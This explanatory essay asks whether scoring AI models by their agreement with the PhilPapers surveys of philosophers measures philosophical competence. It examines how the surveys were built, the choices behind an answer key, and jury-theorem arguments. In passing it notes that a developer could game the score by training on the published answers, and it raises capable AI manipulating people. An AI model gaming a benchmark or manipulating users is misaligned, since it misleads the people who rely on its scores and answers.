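# Scoring AI systems by their agreement with surveyed philosophers

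## Why anyone would compare an AI's answers with philosophers' answers

In 2009 and again in 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed members of their profession on its big questions, including whether God exists, whether people can have free will if earlier causes settle everything they do, and what makes an action right. Their PhilPapers Surveys are probably the closest thing philosophy has to a public record of expert opinion. Anyone can put the same questions to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and count how many of its answers match the philosophers' answers. An agreement score measures how closely the two sets of answers match.

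A high agreement score may be evidence of philosophical competence, meaning the ability to reach well-founded answers to philosophical questions, including new ones, and to tell good arguments from bad. It is not obvious how strong this evidence is, because philosophers disagree about many of these questions and nobody has a list of correct answers to check against.

### Answers that nobody can check

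People want such a measure for practical reasons. Someone may ask a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move a parent into care against her wishes. A company that decides what its AI systems should aim at has to take a view on what is good for people, and may ask an AI to help. Researchers hope to hand over to AI the part of their work that consists of argument. In each case the answer will be fluent and will probably sound sensible, but the person who asked cannot run an experiment or check a proof to find out whether it is right.

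Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call such questions conceptual in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Roughly, a question is conceptual if nobody can realistically find out the ground truth (the known right answer against which machine-learning researchers check a system), no widely accepted method exists for settling it, and people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, and neither is the Riemann hypothesis. Many practical subjects include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In voting theory, for example, whether a set of axioms contradicts itself can be settled by proof, while which properties a voting rule ought to have is conceptual. The lack of ground truth matters for training AI systems as well as for judging them. Cooper and colleagues note that reasoning models made their rapid recent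 gains on tasks with verifiable feedback, such as coding and mathematics.

Philosophy, and ethics above all, never gets empirical feedback, according to Joe Carlsmith in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a January 2026 essay. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, but writes for himself.) Other subjects that are hard to check have workarounds that philosophy lacks. Nobody can test a ten-year forecast today, but a forecaster can practise on shorter questions and be scored on them, and an engineer can try out a safety argument on a system that could do little harm. AI systems may have to answer philosophical questions anyway, and Carlsmith's main example is what counts as manipulation. A very capable system could predict how a person would respond to each way of putting something to her. If the system is unsure whether some form of influence is acceptable,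 it can't simply ask her, since the wording of the question may already decide what she says. People would want to know beforehand whether that system reasons well about manipulation.

### Wei Dai's worry and the reply to it

Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for work in cryptography, has been raising this problem publicly for years. Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) starts from the premise that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. Dai first saw three ways of getting them. People could solve the problems ahead of time and program in the solutions. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Or an AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans. Other people had since suggested a long pause in technological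 progress while humans reflect, and AI systems that stay under the control of users who care about getting philosophy right. Dai thought it would be hard to carry out any of these approaches without something going wrong. Learning from humans is closest to how developers build language models now, and a developer who takes this approach needs some way to tell whether the learning has worked.

Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* explains why an AI might become excellent at science and engineering while staying poor at philosophy. Image generators at the time were good at many things but kept drawing hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Dai found that the usual explanations for this also applied to philosophy: there was little high-quality training material, plenty of unhelpful material was labelled "philosophy", and the subject made up a small share of the training data. There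 was reason to expect that the problem with hands would be fixed, because anyone can see when a hand is wrong, anatomy is well understood, and developers can always photograph more hands. But good philosophy is slow to produce, nobody has a good explicit understanding of how it works, and people can't easily recognise how well they are doing at it. People might therefore rely on an AI for philosophy as well as science and engineering, even though it is poor at philosophy. Dai has since discussed whether such a lag is inevitable in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview from the research organisation Forethought.

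A sceptic in the 2019 discussion doubted the lag and guessed that AI might even narrow the gap between technology and philosophy, reasoning that humans are only just capable of philosophical progress and so leave more room for improvement. The sceptic also called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Dai replied partly that market demand is greater for technical ability than for philosophical ability, so developers may well spend more on technical ability.

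Another reply, from one of Dai's readers, is that philosophical incompetence would be easy to notice. Nobody would employ AI systems as mathematicians if they were bad at mathematics, the reader argued, and people would be unlikely to hand over power to systems they knew to be bad at philosophy. If bad philosophy can pass for good, the reader added, that is one case of a general problem with training AI on human judgment, which also applies to an AI that writes attractive but harmful economic policy. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but was less sure that they could recover from philosophical mistakes.

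An earlier remark by Dai, made in reply to someone else, seems to address the question of noticing. Almost nobody trusted AI with philosophy at the time, Dai said, because it was so plainly bad. If systems appeared to improve more than they really had, many more people might trust them and would be hard to talk out of it.

This part of the dispute depends on how well people can judge philosophy that is as good as their own or better. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who was then a visiting scholar at Forethought, is fairly hopeful. The blogger points out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of recent decades, is doing very good philosophy than to match him. A commenter in a related discussion suggested some caution, using chess as an example. Checking that a move is the best one is no easier than finding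 the best move, and the same could be true of judging an argument that is only as good as its answers to every possible counterargument. Another episode of Forethought's podcast discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

Gross incompetence is probably easy to notice. But Bentham's Bulldog already rates current models' answers above those of most undergraduates, though below those of PhD students and professional philosophers. The likely user has no training in philosophy and may not be able to tell where in that range an answer falls.

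### Agreement with experts as a proxy

People who can't judge an AI's philosophical answers by reading them will want a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly, as an exam mark stands in for what a pupil has learnt. Machine-learning researchers routinely use agreement with experts as a proxy for competence. A test set for software that reads chest X-rays, for instance, may take radiologists' readings as the correct answers. The radiologists don't have to be infallible, only right often enough that software which agrees with them more is probably better. Even Cooper and colleagues, who deliberately avoid marking anyone's conclusions, rely on expert agreement about critiques. They score a model by how closely its ratings of 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, politics and other fields match human experts' ratings. One person, Emery Cooper,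 rated 946 of those critiques.

If training and years of argument make philosophers right more often than chance, an AI's agreement with their answers in the PhilPapers Surveys is some evidence that the AI is right. Philosophers do seem to have found some things out. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that they now plausibly know logical positivism to be false, although serious philosophers once believed it. (It held, roughly, that a statement is meaningless unless experience could check it or it is true by definition.) Another suggested example is that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average well-being of the people in them, is not the right moval view. A system that disagrees with nearly all philosophers on a point like this is probably wrong, unless there is a very good argument for its answer.

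The score also takes little work to produce. Cooper and colleagues take 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate even a short critique for the dataset. A computer can compare a survey answer with a published table almost instantly, without a philosopher, and once the scoring rule is fixed, the result is the same whoever runs the comparison.

Carlsmith's essay offers limited support for a further argument for comparing an AI's answers with philosophers' answers, although he doesn't make it himself. He thinks that parts of philosophy, especially ethics, may have no objectively correct answers, and that people would then need "human-like philosophy" from an AI, the sort that humans would endorse on reflection. On this view, human ways of thinking partly determine the right answer, so human opinion is more than a clue to it.

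What humans would endorse on reflection can differ a lot from what a sample of philosophers chose in 2020. Carlsmith himself says that points of consensus in philosophy feel much less like "ground truth" than empirical results do. In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, Dai says that people disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that much of human philosophy has to be wrong.

A proxy can also work well until somebody starts to aim at it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose the manager of a call centre notices that the best staff finish their calls quickly, and starts paying a bonus for short calls. Soon some staff shorten their calls by hanging up on customers with difficult problems. Before the bonus, calls were short mainly because staff were skilled. Now that staff have a reason to shorten calls in easier ways, the manager can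 no longer learn much from call length about who is good at the job.

An agreement score could also be gamed, meaning raised without raising the quality it stands for. Philosophers' answers are public, so a developer who wanted a high score could train a model on them directly. Even without that intention, the score could be inflated if the model's ordinary training text included enough writing about the survey. Dai raised the general problem by asking whether there were clever ways to make benchmarks (standard tests) for AI philosophy that people could not "easily" Goodhart, or game.

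### Describing, testing knowledge and scoring competence

People put philosophy questions to AI systems for several reasons. One is to find out what a model says about, for example, whether free will is compatible with determinism. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* is a small experiment of this kind on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded. Each model got the same prompt, which asked how it would answer the questions if it had opinions on them. One chose the B-theory of time, on which no moment is specially "now", and said it would switch the trolley in the trolley problem to minimise harm. Researchers can use answers like these to describe the models, much as an opinion poll describes voters, without scoring them.

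The researcher can instead ask what philosophers have said about free will, such as who defended the view that it is compatible with determinism, or how many respondents to the 2020 survey accepted that view. Anyone can look up the answers. Many of the philosophy questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of language models across dozens of subjects, are of this type. They test memory more than reasoning, so a student could get full marks without being able to construct an argument.

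The researcher can also ask for the model's own view and give the model a point if that view matches the leading answer, the one that more respondents accept or lean toward than any other. This is the only practice in which agreement counts as a mark of competence, and the only one in dispute.

No AI laboratory appears to publish such a score as a measure of its models' philosophical competence, and the idea has no known prominent advocate. People who write about AI and philosophy tend to recommend other methods. Bentham's Bulldog wants philosophers to grade AI systems on "philosophical competence, not agreement", with an exception for conclusions so wrong, such as that the Earth is flat, that the reasoning must be badly flawed. Cooper and colleagues grade how well arguments are assessed, because they think arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley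 leave the judging of their *AI philosophy competition* to a committee that includes several philosophers.

The agreement score is an easy measure to use because the survey results are public and the questions come with a short list of possible answers. Researchers who want to know whether models can stand in for philosophers in surveys have already calculated how well the models reproduce philosophers' answers. If a figure like that appears next to each model's name, some readers will take it for a ranking of philosophical ability.

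There are three charges against reading it that way, each of them a claim to test against the evidence:

- Agreement is cheap to imitate, because a model can learn which answers philosophers favour without being able to do philosophy.
- Agreement rewards deference (adopting an answer because others hold it, and not because of the reasons for it) over insight.
- Agreement cannot reveal competence above the field's own, because a system that had found a mistake in the leading answer would lose a point for correcting it.

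## What the surveys of philosophers record

The PhilPapers Surveys record how many philosophers chose each option. Calculating an agreement score also requires an answer key, the list of answers that earn a point, which the surveys don't supply. Whoever writes the key has to decide whose answers to include and what to do with people who chose none of the options. On some questions, the leading answer depends on those decisions.

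### Who answered

In November 2009, Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 philosophers, the regular faculty of 99 departments, to take the first survey online. Sixty-two of the departments were in the United States. According to *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014), 89 of the 99 departments came from the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of PhD programmes in English-speaking countries. Bourget and Chalmers added the other ten, mostly in continental Europe, because they seemed comparably strong in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities. Of the philosophers invited, 931 (47%) completed the survey. It was also open to anyone else, and *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports 3,226 respondents in total, including 829 graduate students and 217 undergraduates. Anyone building a key from the 2009 survey therefore has to use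 the figures for the target group, the philosophers who were invited.

The second survey, which Bourget and Chalmers ran in October and November 2020, targeted a much broader group than the first. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes a target group of 7,685. In six English-speaking countries, the group included all permanent and tenure-track faculty at departments that have at least four members and offer an undergraduate degree. Elsewhere, it included only philosophers with at least one publication in an English-language venue, because Bourget and Chalmers had too little information about anyone else. Of the target group, 1,785 people (23%) completed the survey.

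Most respondents to the wider survey were still analytic philosophers. Of the 1,785, some 1,430 identified with the analytic tradition and 113 with the continental tradition, which runs through Hegel, Heidegger and Foucault. In all, 1,004 worked in the United States. Neither survey had questions from non-Western or non-analytic traditions. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that suited a multiple-choice format and that at least half of the target group would recognise, and they found it too difficult to meet both conditions with questions from outside the analytic canon. They say that in retrospect they could have done more. If a model answered the question about personal identity the way a Buddhist philosopher might, it would probably have to choose "another alternative", which would get no credit under a key made of leading answers.

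Some groups of philosophers were also more likely to respond than others. In 2020, the share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the study of what there is, and of knowledge) was about one and a half times as large among respondents as in the target group, and the share of women was about three quarters as large. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to correct for gender and specialisation. Most results barely changed, but the share who think that true contradictions are impossible fell by almost ten percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers think that other biases they cannot measure probably remain.

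### What a respondent could say

The 2009 survey asked 30 very short questions. One reads, in full, "Mind: non-physicalism or physicalism?" Respondents could accept or lean toward either view, accept both, reject both, or accept an intermediate view or some other alternative. They could also say that the question was too unclear to answer, that there was no fact of the matter, or that they were agnostic or not familiar enough with the issue. Finally, they could choose "other" or skip the question. Bourget and Chalmers knew that many of their labels were ambiguous, but kept them because longer descriptions would have introduced new ambiguities and people would report the results by label anyway.

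The survey's two designers admit that their choice of questions was partly arbitrary. Epistemology, ethics, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind got five questions each, while political philosophy got one. The designers also each included a "pet question" from their own research, one on perception and the other on zombies (imaginary creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness). A model's total score reflects this weighting unless the scorer changes it.

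The 2020 survey kept the old questions and added 70 more. Each respondent got 40 main questions and 10 drawn at random from the other 60, and could then answer the rest. Just over half of the respondents, 925 people, completed all 100. Respondents could now also accept, reject or lean for or against each option separately, which made it easier to endorse several answers.

Bourget and Chalmers checked whether the order of the questions affected the answers. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Among people who took a side on the trolley problem, 89% would switch when the questions came in one order and 78% when they came in the other. This seems unusual, since nine other pairs of related questions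 they had chosen to check showed no reliable effect.

### From near-agreement to an even split

The table below lists ten of the main questions from 2020. The shares include everyone who accepted or leaned toward an answer and exclude people who skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it. The questions are paraphrases, since most respondents saw little more than the labels in brackets. For questions with more than two options, the table shows only the two most popular.

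| Question | Leading answer | Next answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a world outside our minds that we can know about? | Yes (non-skeptical realism), 79.5% | The world depends on minds (idealism), 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Do our best scientific theories describe reality, even the parts nobody can observe? | Yes (scientific realism), 72.4% | No (scientific anti-realism), 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Is there a God? | No (atheism), 66.9% | Yes (theism), 18.9% | 14.0% |
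| Should one divert the trolley? | Yes (switch), 63.4% | No (don't switch), 13.3% | 23.4% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes (moral realism), 62.1% | No (moral anti-realism), 26.1% | 11.8% |
| Can people be free if earlier causes settle what they do? | Yes (compatibilism), 59.2% | No, but people are free (libertarianism), 18.8% | 11.4% |
| Is the mind wholly physical? | Yes (physicalism), 51.9% | No (non-physicalism), 32.1% | 15.9% |
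| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | No (nominalism), 41.9% | Yes (Platonism), 38.4% | 19.7% |
| What is the best general approach to ethics? | Good character (virtue ethics), 37.0% | Duties and rights (deontology), 32.1% | 18.2% |
| What kind of meaning does life have? | Subjective, 33.0% | Objective, 32.1% | 23.6% |

It seems reasonable to speak of a professional view on the questions at the top of the table, but at the bottom the leading answer has the support of only a third of philosophers, and the runner-up has nearly as much. On the meaning of life, "objective" would have tied for first if 17 more people had chosen it. A scorer who awards one point per question treats all these cases alike, unless she weights the questions or drops the close ones.

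In 2020, the leading answer had the support of less than half of the people who answered on 16 of the 40 main questions. In 2009, it had the support of less than half of everyone who took the survey on 16 of 30 questions. The leading answers' shares in 2009 add up to about 14.5, which is the average score out of 30 that respondents would have received if marked against those answers.

### How to count "lean" and "other"

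These figures depend on how the analyst counts people who didn't pick a side. One question sets the B-theory of time against the A-theory, on which there is a privileged present. In 2020, 38% of those who felt able to answer supported the B-theory, but they made up only 24% of all 1,785 respondents, because more than a third skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it. If such people are included, the leading answer falls short of half on 24 of the main questions instead of 16.

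The same choice matters even more for 2009. If an analyst leaves out everyone who gave any kind of "other" answer, 14 of the 16 leading answers that had fallen short of half reach it. The exceptions are the questions on ethical theory and zombies. This is partly arithmetic, since one of two options must get at least half once all other answers are removed. An analyst can therefore use the answers of the same 931 people to show either majorities or division.

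Leaving out the "other" answers also discards real opinions. When Bourget and Chalmers asked in 2009 whether knowledge rests mainly on experience (empiricism) or on reason (rationalism), 35% favoured empiricism, 28% favoured rationalism and 37% gave some other answer. About 11% of all respondents held an intermediate view, 10% found the question too unclear and 6% accepted both options. Specialists were more likely than non-specialists to reject the options, and 39% of them did so on this question. If the answer key credits only empiricism, a model that calls the question a false choice gets no point, although that is a respectable answer among specialists.

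The "lean toward" answers raise a similar problem. Analysts usually add the people who lean toward a view to those who accept it. Counting only acceptance in the 2009 results would change the leading answer on three questions: whether aesthetic value is objective, whether moral judgments motivate by themselves, and whether a person survives teletransportation, in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy from new matter. Survival led by 36% to 31% with leaners included, but more people accepted that the person dies (17%) than that the person survives (14%). PhilPapers, the online philosophy database behind the surveys, also publishes weighted results, in which accepting a view counts for 100, leaning toward it for 75, a neutral answer for 50, leaning toward another option for 25 and rejecting the view for 0. With weights like these, survival would have led by less than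 one point in 2009. It's hard to see why a model should gain or lose a mark on a question this close.

The percentages also depend on how the analyst counts people who endorsed several answers. In 2020, 63% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that gender is social, but only 43% chose that view alone. The official PhilPapers *Survey Results* put "other" at 36% here, while the published paper has 15%, apparently because the website includes people who combined options. If the analyst counts only people who chose a single answer, the leading answer falls below half on at least six more of the main 2020 questions.

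### What changed between 2009 and 2020

The headline results of the two surveys cannot be compared directly, because the population, the answer format and the treatment of unfamiliar questions all changed. For a fairer comparison, Bourget and Chalmers took the 648 philosophers who responded in 2020 from 100 departments similar to the original 99, and counted only those who endorsed a single option.

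Change between the surveys is measured by "swing", which is the change in an option's share minus the average change for all the options on that question. Support for classical logic, the standard system in introductory courses, fell from 51.6% to 39.8%, while support for non-classical logic rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%. Non-classical logic nevertheless had a swing of 6.7 points in its favour, the largest of any position, because support for classical logic fell so much. Most of the share that classical logic lost went to "other", which grew from 33% to 43%. Some of that growth may be due to the new form, which made it easier to endorse both logics.

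Other changes were mostly small. Philosophers moved toward compatibilism about free will and toward contextualism about knowledge claims (the view that context affects whether it is true to say that someone "knows" something). The leading answer changed on two questions. A narrow plurality now took aesthetic value to be subjective, and externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it, overtook internalism. A model that gave the leading answers from 2009 would lose two points if scored against those from 2020.

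Individual philosophers changed their answers even less. Among people who responded in both years, most swings were under two points. The largest swing was on the trolley problem, where support for switching fell from 75% to 67%. Bourget and Chalmers take the small swings to support the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views. Much, but not all, of the change in the profession seems to come from younger philosophers replacing older ones.

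### Answers that go together

Philosophers' answers to some questions predict their answers to others. A correlation of 1 means that two answers always rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. In the 2020 results, belief in God correlates at 0.72 with the view that a designer explains why the laws of physics are suited to life. The view that people would survive teletransportation correlates at 0.65 with the view that they would survive having their brains replaced by digital emulations.

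Bourget and Chalmers looked for larger patterns using principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of answers that account for the most variation between respondents. In the 2009 survey, seven combinations accounted for 43% of the variation in answers to 30 questions. The first combines belief in God, libertarian free will and a non-physical mind with the rejection of naturalism (roughly, the view that the natural world is all there is). They concluded that philosophical views "tend to come in packages".

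The evidence from 2020 suggests that philosophers' views are more loosely linked. With 101 answers in the analysis, the top two combinations of answers accounted for 12% and 9% of the variation. Whether a philosopher believes in God, one of the two best single predictors, explained only 3.5% of the variation in philosophers' other answers. The percentages from the two years aren't directly comparable, because an analysis with more answers has more variation to explain. Bourget and Chalmers also warn that all such results depend heavily on the choice of questions.

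Philosophers' answers to different questions are correlated, so an agreement score based on 30 questions amounts to somewhat fewer than 30 separate tests. If a model's answers are correlated in the same way, a model that rejects naturalism will probably also lose points on God, the mind and free will, even though it may have made only one unpopular judgment.

### Whose answers make the key

So far the answer key has come from everyone who responded, but it may seem more sensible to use only specialists' answers. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers matched each question with one or two areas of specialisation and compared specialists with everyone else, leaving out "other" answers. The gap was widest in the philosophy of religion, where about 78% of specialists accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers.

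Suppose somebody marks a model on five of the 2020 questions, using one key from all respondents and another from the relevant specialists.

| Question | Key from all respondents | Key from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem | Switch | Switch (normative ethics) |
| Science | Scientific realism | Scientific realism (philosophy of science) |
| God | Atheism | Theism (philosophy of religion) |
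| Why the laws of physics suit life | Brute fact | Design (philosophy of religion) |
| Abstract objects | Nominalism | Platonism (metaphysics) |

A model that always gives the popular answer scores five out of five with the general key and two out of five with the specialist key. The example exaggerates the difference between the keys, because three of the five questions were chosen because the keys give different answers to them. Specialists are often more likely than other philosophers to hold the leading view. For example, 88% of specialists in normative ethics would switch the trolley, compared with 82% of other philosophers. But the question about God is well known, and anyone scoring a model has to decide whose answers count.

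An obvious objection to the specialist key is that people who already believe in God may be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion, in which case the 78% would reflect who enters the field more than what they learn there. Alternatively, knowing the arguments well may move people toward theism. Bourget and Chalmers say there is perhaps a case for giving specialists extra weight where specialising has shaped their views, but their data can't show whether specialising changed people's views or their views led them to specialise. A scorer who accepts the specialists' view on the trolley problem but rejects it on God needs a reason from outside the survey.

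Sometimes it isn't clear who the specialists are. The principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything has an explanation, was central to the philosophy of Leibniz and Spinoza, and metaphysicians still argue about it. Among specialists in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophy who took a side, 60% thought the principle true, compared with only 36% among metaphysicians. Both groups have a good claim to know the subject, so anyone building an answer key from specialists' views would have to choose between them or combine their answers.

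The leading answer can also depend on how broadly the profession is sampled. In 2020 the full group of respondents and those from the 100 departments resembling the 2009 set had different leading answers on at least five questions. The full group favoured nominalism, virtue ethics, objective aesthetic value, internalism about moral motivation, and death in the teletransporter. The narrower group favoured Platonism, deontology, subjective aesthetic value, externalism, and survival. An answer key records only which side is ahead, but all of these margins are small and I wouldn't read much into any one of them.

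### What Bourget and Chalmers say the results are for

Neither paper proposes using the results as an answer key for people or machines. Bourget and Chalmers describe the 2009 survey as data-gathering in the sociology of philosophy, and hope that future historians will find it useful. They also see a more immediate use in correcting philosophers' beliefs about what their colleagues think. Philosophers constantly rely on these beliefs, for instance when deciding which assumptions they can make without argument, and the beliefs are often wrong.

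In a "metasurvey", 216 members of the 2009 survey's target group estimated how their colleagues had answered. The average estimate was off by about 15 percentage points. As a group, the philosophers expected an even split on whether there is a real distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") and truths that depend on how the world is, but 71% of those who took a side accepted the distinction. On four questions, the group was wrong about which answer was most popular. The survey is therefore a better guide to what philosophers believe than a philosopher's estimate, and a model that has learned from philosophers' remarks about what "most philosophers" think may have learned their mistakes too.

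Bourget and Chalmers have twice declined to claim that their survey results are evidence about which philosophical views are true. In 2014, they set out the case for the claim by comparing philosophy with science, where people treat expert agreement as strong evidence about evolution or climate change, but they pointed out that philosophy arguably converges less over time than science does. After the second survey, they declined because it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

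## Whether philosophers' leading answers are a guide to truth

Anyone who treats a high agreement score as a sign of competence must assume some version of the claim that the majority view among philosophers tends to be right, a claim Bourget and Chalmers don't make. One argument for it is that even if a single philosopher does only slightly better than a coin toss at deciding whether, say, the mind is wholly physical, a majority of many such philosophers might still be right most of the time.

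### What a large group can do

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out conditions under which a majority is likely to be right. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and it makes two assumptions. The first is that every voter has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. The second is that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right gives no information about whether another is. If both assumptions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (leaving aside ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann liken the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

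If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. If 1,785 voters, the number who completed the 2020 survey, are each independently right 51% of the time, about 910 will be right on an average question, and a majority is 893. The number who are right has a standard deviation of about 21, so the majority is right about 80% of the time.

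| Each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,785 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 58% | 80% |
| 49% | 42% | 20% |
| 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |

If voters are each right slightly less than half the time, a large group's majority vote is right much less often than any one member. Anyone making the argument therefore needs a separate reason to think philosophers are right more than half the time, because the theorem assumes this and can't support it.

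The size of a majority doesn't show whether philosophers are likely to be right. Among philosophers who took a side on God in 2020, about 78% chose atheism. One would expect that result if atheism is true and each philosopher has a 78% chance of getting the question right, but also if theism is true and each has a 22% chance.

### Shared teachers and shared books

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that voters may not be independent even if they vote in secret and don't influence each other. Voters who never meet can still share evidence, concepts and methods, and if these are misleading, many voters will go wrong together.

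Philosophers read many of the same articles and learn to argue from the same imaginary cases. Where they study also affects their views. Jason Brennan, in *Scepticism about Philosophy* (2010), thinks that a graduate student in ethics at Harvard is probably more likely to become a Kantian than one at the Australian National University. Selection into the profession probably makes philosophers more alike. A student who thinks the discipline's usual way of arguing is hopeless is unlikely to spend six years on a doctorate in it, and if she does, most of the people deciding whether to hire her will disagree with her.

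*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes philosophers as highly suspicious of taking for granted what other experts say, and mentions the suggestion that doing so would be anti-philosophical. This suspicion probably reduces direct copying, but it doesn't make philosophers' answers fully independent, because two philosophers who each check an argument for themselves are still checking the same argument, after similar training.

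Even a little copying can make a majority much less reliable. In one classical model, each voter sometimes copies an "opinion leader". Suppose that the leader is right 51% of the time, and that each of the others copies her one time in ten and otherwise judges alone, also with 51% accuracy. When she is right, each of the others is right about 56% of the time, and the majority is almost certain to be right. When she is wrong, that figure falls to about 46%, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The majority of 1,785 philosophers is therefore right 51% of the time, no more often than the leader alone.

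Holding the shared influences fixed can formally restore independence. Suppose everyone has read the same misleading argument. Once we know this, finding out that one reader fell for it may not help us predict whether the next one did. But then the theorem's other assumption, competence, fails, because most readers will be wrong on this question. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. They prefer a version of the theorem that assumes only that voters' accuracy is above one half by a given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. In that version, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy is limited to roughly the chance that the shared evidence supports the right answer. If philosophers' shared arguments support the right answer on 70% of questions, a survey of ten thousand philosophers will be right on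 about 70% of questions. Adding respondents mostly gives a more precise estimate of what philosophers think.

### Why philosophers haven't converged

Physicists also share teachers and textbooks, but few people distrust what physicists agree on for that reason. One difference is that physicists' shared methods have repeatedly brought them to agreement on questions that used to divide them. Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that this has rarely happened with the large questions of philosophy. He holds that there has not been "large collective convergence to the truth" on them, where "large" means as much as in mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period.

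Chalmers compares progress on two lists of problems. The mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 open problems in 1900, and mathematicians have since clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems and have come close on almost none. Chalmers also picks out eight questions from the 2009 survey that were certainly among the big questions of the past. A view got more than 60% support on only two of them, God and the external world. The comparison of lists is suggestive at best, since Hilbert chose problems he hoped people could solve. Chalmers says a proper test would need surveys of philosophers and scientists from 1809 and 1909.

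A common reply is that when people find a reliable way of answering some philosophical questions, those questions become part of physics, psychology or linguistics, and only the unanswered ones are still called philosophy. Chalmers thinks this is partly right, but points out that the new subjects often leave the original questions open. Psychology, for example, has not done much to settle how mind and body are related. The reply is also not much use to anyone building an answer key, because the questions in the PhilPapers Surveys are the ones that remained in philosophy.

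Chalmers attributes much of the disagreement among philosophers to the premises of their arguments. Mathematicians start from axioms and chemists from observations, which their colleagues can't easily reject. A philosopher arguing for a strong conclusion nearly always needs a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much, and denying it leaves them with a more sophisticated version of their old view. Chalmers finds about as much disagreement among the ablest philosophers as among the rest, which is disappointing if one hopes that philosophical ability brings people closer to the truth.

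He does think that philosophers have converged on smaller questions, and especially on negative claims. For example, they now nearly all accept that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but she doesn't seem to know the time. A defender of philosophical progress gives another example on the blog of Oxford University Press (2018). Philosophers in the 1960s wondered how there could be causes in history, given that causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others developed accounts of causation that link causes to laws more loosely, so the puzzle no longer arises in its old form.

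These cases are some evidence that philosophers' agreement can be worth following. But the surveys mostly ask which general view is right, and philosophers' record on such questions is much worse. A test made of views that philosophers have refuted would more plausibly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### What an outsider should conclude

Brennan asks what disagreement among philosophers means for someone who has no philosophical views yet and who cares equally about gaining true ones and avoiding false ones. Suppose there are ten theories of consciousness, each supported by a tenth of philosophers, and the ten groups are about equally capable and well informed. If she studies the subject, she will probably end up believing one of the ten, and before she starts, her chance of picking the true one is about one in ten. Brennan compares her to a passenger who wants to go to São Paulo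 and boards a random flight out of Dallas. He concludes that she should stay agnostic, even if philosophers who already hold views are justified in keeping them.

Mark Walker (2022), in *Na-Na, Na-Na, Boo-Boo, the Accuracy of Your Philosophical Beliefs Is Doo-Doo*, goes further and recommends disbelieving every position in many disputes with three or more rival views. Suppose exactly one of three views is true. Someone who disbelieves all three is right about two of them. A philosopher who believes one and disbelieves the others is right about all three if the view she believes is true, and about only one if it is false. On average, philosophers are therefore right about more of the views than someone who disbelieves all three only if more than half of them believe the true one. This is impossible when no view has the support of half the profession, as with the main theories in ethics.

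Chalmers partly disagrees. He says that a good argument can give someone knowledge even when her peers reject it, though serious disagreement does prevent the profession from knowing the answer collectively. But this is little help to someone who relies on a survey, because it shows how many philosophers hold each view and not which of them have the good argument.

Leading answers can be a useful proxy for truth without meeting the standard of Brennan's agnostic, who wants a better than even chance of being right. They only have to be true more often than the alternatives, so that a model that gives them has more true answers on average. Brennan allows that philosophers may be twice as likely as other people to have true answers. He also considers that each theory may be likely to be true "in proportion to how many good philosophers accept" it, in which case the leading answer is always the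 most likely to be true. Virtue ethics, which led the 2020 question on ethical theory, would then have a 37% chance of being true, so even the most likely answer would probably be wrong. Brennan assumes this proportional rule for the sake of argument and gives no evidence for it.

### Whether a survey answer is a belief

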